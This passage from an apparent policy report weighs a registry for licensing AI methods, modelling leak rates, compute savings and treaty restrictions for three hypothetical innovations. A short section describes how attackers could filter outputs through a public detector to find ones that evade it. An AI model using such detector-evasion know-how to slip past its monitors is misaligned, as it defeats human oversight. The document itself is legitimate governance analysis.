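| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute matters most at the frontier. The best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold, and compute explained an estimated 77 per cent of the top model's performance in the first period and 88 per cent in the last. For the small model, better technique made up for the loss of compute, with shared and company-specific improvements contributing about equally. With small developers included, the compute needed for this modest score fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. But the count covers only a model's own training, so it understates the compute behind a small model that learned from a large teacher.

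### How firm these numbers are

The scores in this study were measured, but the company and period terms were inferred from a regression, and nobody observed the techniques themselves. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model from xAI. If GPT-4.5 really used a tenth as much, the contribution of compute in the table would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from this source, and compute remained the main driver.

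The 7.5-fold gain is less certain. The same formula gives a shared gain of only 2.2-fold when applied to the regression on 122 models from major developers, but about 50-fold for the 61 largest of those models. Both samples are too small to give reliable figures, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the sample. On a mathematics test, the shared gain was 11-fold.

A single broad test also can't show whether a technique made models much better at one dangerous task. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which spend extra computing power working through a problem before answering. When the researchers added ten such models, compute still mattered most at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. Post-training is central to how developers make these models, so the study is probably better evidence about A than about B.

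More recent price data point in a similar direction. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After allowing for cheaper chips and stronger competition, they attributed about a threefold fall a year to better methods. But the cost of running the best models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year over the same period.

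### How fast the value fades

Owners of innovations also care how long their advantage earns money. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 per cent in a year, mostly because rivals released newer models.

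The ability that a company carried over into its next models lost value much more slowly. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply a loss of roughly 40 to 50 per cent a year. A training recipe is closer to this carried-over ability, because its owner can use it again in every new training run. The comparison is loose, since the estimate covers everything a company carries forward and is based on customers who are unusually ready to switch. Even so, the sale of one model is a poor guide to what its training recipe is worth.

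### Who could use A and B

The value of A depends on how much computing power its holder already has. The table below uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. The assumed speed of each H100 chip is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed. The figure for the computing B requires, 10²¹ operations, is invented.

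| Chips available | Train a Kimi K2.5 without A | Train it with A | Apply B to an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57 years | 19 years | 3.6 days |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 18 months | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.5 months | 8 weeks | 42 minutes |
| 10,000 | 17 days | 6 days | 4 minutes |

A is useless to a group with eight chips, which would do better to download Kimi K2.5 for free. A company with a thousand chips could use A to train three such models in the time it now needs for one. A makes the most difference to developers with slightly too few chips to train a model of this size in a reasonable time, such as a well-funded start-up or a government laboratory with a few hundred. It would not bring them to the frontier. Epoch AI's figure for training Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take a thousand chips about forty years without A and about thirteen with it.

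The few companies that already have huge clusters could therefore do the most with A, and they are also the most likely to match it on their own. If one of them releases open-weight models, the public benefits from the recipe too.

B is within reach of almost anyone. A university group, a small company or a criminal gang could rent eight chips for a few days. The largest open-weight models may not fit in the memory of so few chips, but smaller ones are also improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

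If B only lifts open-weight models to the level of today's best closed ones, the open-weight gap suggests that keeping B secret would delay this by roughly three to seven months, according to most of the estimates. If B gives open-weight models a dangerous ability that no released model has, the gap can't be used to estimate the delay, which would last until somebody else finds B or another way to the same result. Many people could be looking, because B is so cheap to test.

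## Would licensed sharing speed or slow the spread of dangerous capabilities?

A registry could speed or slow the spread of a dangerous capability. If the owner of B, the cheap post-training method for open-weight models, would otherwise have kept it secret, each licensed reader is one more person who might leak it. But if the owner was about to publish B, a sealed deposit keeps it from most people for longer. Both arguments are reasonable, but each rests on premises that hold only for some innovations.

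### The argument that sharing speeds things up

The argument that licensed sharing would speed the spread of dangerous capabilities assumes that licensees gain methods they lacked, that the most advanced models therefore improve faster, that trailing developers copy the improvements, and that safeguards do not keep pace.

The first premise is nearly always true, since few firms would pay for a method they already had. How much a licensee gains is less certain. Caputo points out that DeepSeek replicated OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within a few months, even though outsiders knew little about how it worked. A licensee that was three months from finding A, the recipe that cuts training compute threefold, would gain only those three months.

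The second premise depends on who owns A. A leading developer that owns A already uses it, so licensing it to rivals helps them catch up without improving the best models. If the owner is a small research firm with no computing cluster, licensing A to the leading developer does improve the best models, though computing power still matters more at the frontier than technique. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) thought that more openness would probably speed up the field, but only modestly.

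Bostrom worried more about a close race than a fast one. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test safety controls after finishing the rest of an advanced system. It has time to do this if it leads by a year, but if it leads by three months, the delay would put it behind a less careful rival, so it may skip the controls. Licensing A to the leader's rivals could therefore be dangerous by shrinking the lead, even if no model became more capable than the leader's.

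Other writers disagree about whether such leads last long enough to matter. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would leave none. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so governments should not give up safety rules for a lead that will soon vanish. Abiri was writing about regulation, but the point also weakens the case against licensing, because sharing A only slightly reduces the leader's safety margin if rivals were about to catch up anyway.

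The third premise, that followers copy the leaders, is well supported, but most of the copying happens without any licence. In the earlier paper *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom suggested that secrets may also leak faster as a lead grows, though he offered this as a possibility and did not measure it. If a country can keep its weapons secret only until they are about one generation ahead of its enemy's, inventing new generations faster does not lengthen its lead and just brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. The gap between open and closed AI models has stayed at a matter of months during rapid progress, which fits this pattern.

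Bostrom's 2017 paper supports the fourth premise by arguing that safety researchers already share much of their work, so extra openness helps other AI research more. A registry could partly correct this by spreading safety techniques and warning defenders early. Some safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work regardless of what models can do. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma thinks that in the long run, controlling the models matters less than controlling whatever allows them to cause harm.

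### The argument that sharing slows things down

The opposite argument is that sealing an innovation delays its spread, that licence terms bind its users, and that oversight bodies can see what is coming. This assumes that, without a registry, the owner would publish the innovation or a thief would take it.

The first premise is often right about universities, where careers depend on publishing, but it describes the big AI companies poorly. According to *Situational Awareness*, the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances by 2024.

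Theft is a more serious possibility for these companies. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that protecting such secrets is probably more neglected than protecting model weights. However, a company can improve its security without licensing anything. Aschenbrenner thought better security was feasible because only a few dozen people at a lab need the details of a given breakthrough. Trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

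Sealing delays an innovation's spread only if outsiders can't easily find it themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open-weight models catch up with released closed models in only a few months. Aschenbrenner had expected secret methods to put a few American labs far ahead of open models, unless the secrets leaked at once. Leaks may explain part of the quick catch-up, but so may rediscovery, distillation and published research, none of which a sealed deposit prevents.

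Licence terms bind only the people who sign them, and many breaches are hard to detect. But a published method comes with no enforceable terms, so the premise that licensing slows the spread of dangerous capabilities is fairly strong if the method would otherwise be published. If it would otherwise be kept secret, the terms only limit a risk that the licence itself created.

The last premise, about oversight, is incomplete. Officials see only what owners choose to deposit in a voluntary registry, and an owner who expects trouble won't deposit anything. Seeing an innovation is also useful only if someone can act on it, for example by correcting a compute threshold or warning open-weight developers.

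### A model of the difference

A simple calculation can show when each argument wins. All the numbers are invented.

If outsiders get a secret innovation, through theft or their own research, at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, the average wait is 1/0.5, or two years. Sharing it with forty licensed readers who each leak at a rate of 0.01 a year would add 0.4 to that rate, bringing it to 0.9 and shortening the average wait by almost eleven months, to about 1.1 years.

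Now assume that the owner had planned to publish after six months. Without the registry, outsiders would have waited a little over five months on average, because theft or rediscovery sometimes comes first. With the registry and its forty readers, they wait 1.1 years, so in this case the registry delays the spread by eight months.

To cover the cases in between, let *λ* be the rate at which outsiders would get the secret anyway, *n* the number of readers and *q* each reader's leak rate. Let *p* be the probability that the owner would otherwise have published after *T* years. Then:

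- average wait with the registry = 1 / (λ + nq)
- average wait without it = (1 − p × e^(−λT)) / λ

The table changes the example one or two inputs at a time.

| Situation | Wait without the registry | Wait with it | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner would have kept the secret, forty readers | 24 months | 13 months | 11 months sooner |
| Owner would have published after six months | 5 months | 13 months | 8 months later |
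| Even chance of publication after six months | 15 months | 13 months | 1 month sooner |
| Secret, but only ten readers | 24 months | 20 months | 4 months sooner |
| Secret, forty readers who each leak at 0.001 | 24 months | 22 months | 2 months sooner |
| Secret, but easy to rediscover (λ = 2) | 6 months | 5 months | 1 month sooner |

Setting the two waits equal gives the break-even condition:

p = e^(λT) × nq / (λ + nq)

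The registry slows the spread if the true probability of publication is above the break-even point, which is 57 per cent in the original example. With ten readers the break-even point falls to 21 per cent, so a registry that admits few people can slow the spread even if the owner was much less likely to publish. If the owner was certain to publish after six months, the registry could admit about 175 readers before it leaked faster than the owner would have published.

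When the owner would never have published, *p* is zero, and sharing slows the spread only if it lowers *λ* by more than the risk the readers add. *λ* could fall if licensees stopped looking for the method themselves. Suppose 0.3 of the original 0.5 came from rivals who would have found the method and then published it or let it leak. If all of them took licences and gave up their own research, *λ* would fall to 0.2. The average wait would then rise from 24 to 40 months with ten readers, but fall to 20 months with forty.

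The model leaves out a lot. It treats all outsiders alike, although a hobbyist and a foreign intelligence agency would do different things with B. It measures only time, so it doesn't show whether eight more months would help defenders or merely postpone the same harm. It also excludes what the licensees themselves do with the innovation, which is the main concern with A.

### Attackers and defenders

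Whether a leak does harm depends on whether the knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed a framework for judging this after a dispute over GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI had held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that the delay was pointless. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers publish software flaws after a short warning.

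Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software vulnerabilities works because patches are usually quick to write and easy to spread. In other fields, defenses can be harder to develop or put in place. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks. Similarly, knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear weapons.

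Under the framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help misuse more than defence in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, and stressed that openness has other benefits that could outweigh the harm.

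The people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For A, this is a narrow group of organisations with a fairly large cluster but a weaker research team. For B, it includes almost anyone who can rent eight chips and follow instructions.

Their examples were mostly about deceiving people, such as a criminal who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Much of the concern in 2026 is about hacking, which patches can help prevent, so giving defenders a head start helps more than those examples suggest. If B made open-weight models better at finding software flaws, the registry could run B for software makers first so they could fix the flaws it found. If B helped people make biological weapons, there might be no quick defence, and defenders would learn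 little of use from reading it.

Shevlane and Dafoe would also object to part of the calculation above, because the rate *λ* includes the chance that another research group publishes the same method. Both think researchers should ignore that chance when deciding whether to publish, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, five groups that had each found B could all publish it because each expected another to do so. A forecast still has to include such behaviour, but a registry is better placed than any single group to change it, because it can offer all five the same terms.

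### Applying this to A and B

For A, the leak rate matters less than the choice of licensees. If rivals would match A in thirteen months on average, *λ* is about 0.92 per year. Five licensed companies with twenty readers each would add 1.0 through leaks, cutting the average wait to about six months. But most outsiders who obtained A through a leak would have no cluster to use it on, so the greater risk comes from the licensees, which have the chips. Licensing A to the leader would advance the frontier, while licensing it to the leader's closest rivals would make the race closer.

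It is less dangerous to license A to firms well behind the frontier, or to wait until rivals have nearly caught up, though by then few would pay much for it. Overall, licensing A seems to do little for safety. Most of the safety benefit comes from telling regulators about the threefold saving, which can be done without sharing the recipe.

B is a better candidate for sealing if very few people read it. With three readers who each leak at 0.01, and the original values of *λ* and *T*, the break-even probability of publication is about 7 per cent. Taking a deposit from a university group that would normally publish B almost certainly delays its spread. A deposit from a secretive company probably speeds the spread slightly, so the company would do better to keep the file and run tests for others on request.

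The registry should therefore seek entries like B from people who publish, and pay them enough to delay publication. A commercial registry would do nearly the opposite, since its best customers would be the companies with the most valuable secrets. The break-even point of 7 per cent also depends on nobody being able to work out B from the service's results. If customers could do that at a rate of 0.1 a year, it would rise to about 26 per cent.

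### Whether to register C at all

C, the monitoring technique, should spread quickly. If ten developers each take two months to negotiate a licence, the world loses twenty developer-months of monitoring and gets very little in return. Bostrom's 2017 paper singles out openness about safety measures as plausibly good for both present and future generations. The owner should normally publish C and register only a dated fingerprint.

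There is one good reason to hold something back, which is that attackers can use a public detector to find what evades it. University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that when the team filtered Grover's articles through the detector, the ones that got past were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles this way too. C's owner could publish the method and let each developer train a private version, so that attackers have no public copy to practise against.

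Deciding whether to publish a safety technique is harder when it also makes models more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, made models better behaved and also far more useful. The decision depends first on the size of the capability gain. If C also cut training compute by 10 per cent, publishing it would give everyone a little over a month of ordinary progress, at the rate that RAND cites. A monitor that works seems worth that. If C cut compute by half, publishing it would give everyone eight months of progress, and the decision would be much less clear.

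It also matters whether developers can get the saving without running the monitor. If the saving comes from a separate trick, the owner can publish the monitor and treat the trick like A. If the two can't be separated, the case for publishing is stronger than for an ordinary safety technique. Bostrom worried that in a close race developers would drop any safety measure that made their models worse, but they would adopt this one out of self-interest.

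Techniques are difficult to handle when a single description teaches both safe and harmful uses. For example, the same feedback method that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests can train it to fulfil them. If such a technique greatly increases capability, a fair compromise may be to license it free to the leading developers for a few months and then publish it. The developers with the most capable models would get the safety benefit immediately, and evaluators would have time to test the technique's effect on open-weight models.

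### Restricting the research itself

Some researchers think controlled sharing is too weak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research into better AI methods. The team, also from MIRI, thinks that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods.

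They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on computing power would fail without such restrictions. By their figures, the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so after three years a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

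An international body would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue if governments monitored it. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. A is clearly restricted research, because it greatly reduces the computing needed for a capable model. If the body classed A as prohibited, a licence to share it would break the treaty. C would probably remain legal.

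The treaty includes something like a registry. Each country would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries of restricted material, and would pass the reports to the international body. But the purpose would be to contain the discoveries, and the treaty has no provision for licensing them.

Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because few people can do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, whom governments could interview. They also propose protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. They concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice. Such a group could find a method like B.

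Caputo is much more sceptical, arguing that regulating ideas is extremely difficult and could stifle the benefits of AI and invite serious abuse. Making researchers register possible breakthroughs with the government would burden them for uncertain benefits, and regulators might not know which information to look for. Caputo would accept restrictions only in extremely narrow and dangerous areas. These are strong objections to compulsory registration of every innovation, but weaker ones to a voluntary registry that seals a handful of entries like B.

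Caputo also mentions patent buyouts, in which a government pays an inventor for the rights to an invention. Under a similar scheme for the registry, the government could buy C and give it away, or buy B before publication and keep it sealed, so that B's finders would not lose money by staying silent.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would centralise AI hardware and track researchers, which an authoritarian government could exploit. They argue that doing nothing is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. This argument will persuade only readers who expect that technology soon. A government could misuse a list of researchers right away, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

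Defenders of open research dispute the size of the danger. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the near-term dangers of proprietary systems much greater than "any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open ones. Another supporter it quotes suspects that some large companies call for licensing because they do not want to compete with open source. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* is more moderate. It favours open weights as a starting point, with simple documentation that lets outsiders audit a model, and argues that well-chosen openness builds talent and speeds adoption.

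These arguments are mainly about models, but they apply to most techniques too. They are convincing for C and for the many minor methods that make AI cheaper without making it dangerous. They are weaker for B, because the general benefits of openness don't show that publishing a particular dangerous method is worthwhile. A registry that sealed only a few such entries would also leave open development largely intact.

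Barnett and Scher, who support controls, list the cost of those controls among their open questions, along with how to limit the spread of a secret that is already out. In RAND's security framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

### Who gains power

Licensed sharing could concentrate power even if nothing leaked. Bostrom's 2017 paper compares two extremes. If every developer must discover everything alone, large teams have a more than proportional advantage, because only they can make all the necessary discoveries. If everybody shares everything, a small team can win by adding one last idea, unless computing power is the bottleneck. In a closed registry, which falls between these extremes, members pool their discoveries while outsiders work alone, so the gap between the two groups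 could grow larger than it would with no sharing.

This matters most for A. If the three companies with the largest clusters exchange several such recipes, each gets the others' savings on top of its own. Open publication would have given the same savings to hundreds of developers, including reckless ones. The registry could reduce the imbalance by publishing each entry once it is no longer sensitive. The owner of A would lose little if it were published on a fixed date about thirteen months after deposit.

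### What secrecy gives away

Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. Several types apply to a registry. The full text of B is a data hazard because it contains the details. The fact that a cheap method like B exists is an idea hazard, because knowing this may be enough for a capable team to find it. Pointing out which public facts are important can also create an attention hazard.

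Secrecy can also draw attention to what it hides. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it. A halt in publication can be just as revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

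A catalogue could have the same effect. Suppose ten groups are looking for B and each finds it at a rate of 0.05 a year, so *λ* is the original 0.5. If a catalogue entry persuades another ten groups to start looking, *λ* doubles to 1.0 and the average wait falls from two years to one. This does more damage than forty readers, even if nobody opens the file. The registry should leave entries like B out of its catalogue and avoid publishing how many sealed entries it holds on each subject. Even then, an observant rival may notice if researchers in one area suddenly stop publishing because of the registry.

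### Keeping the best work back

Owners may deposit their ordinary methods and keep the best ones secret. A company gains little by licensing a recipe that gives it a clear lead, and officials might restrict a recipe that looks dangerous. The registry would then fill with second-rate entries, and a regulator that relied on it would underestimate how fast the frontier was moving. The regulator could compare the compute savings in the registry with what new models achieve for their compute, but this would reveal only the biggest gaps.

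Payment can also lead people to keep harmless work secret. A researcher who would have published a useful data-cleaning method might instead seal it in the hope of earning licence fees, and everyone else would lose a free improvement. The registry could avoid this by paying people to withhold work only after a reviewer agrees that publishing it would be dangerous.

Money may not be enough to attract the best researchers. Bostrom observed in 2017 that AI researchers preferred employers who let them publish, partly because papers build a reputation, and that this mattered most to talented young people. A sealed entry doesn't build its inventor's reputation. The registry could offer a certificate stating that independent reviewers had found the work important, without describing the work. For B, the inventor should probably keep the certificate private for a while to avoid attracting spies.
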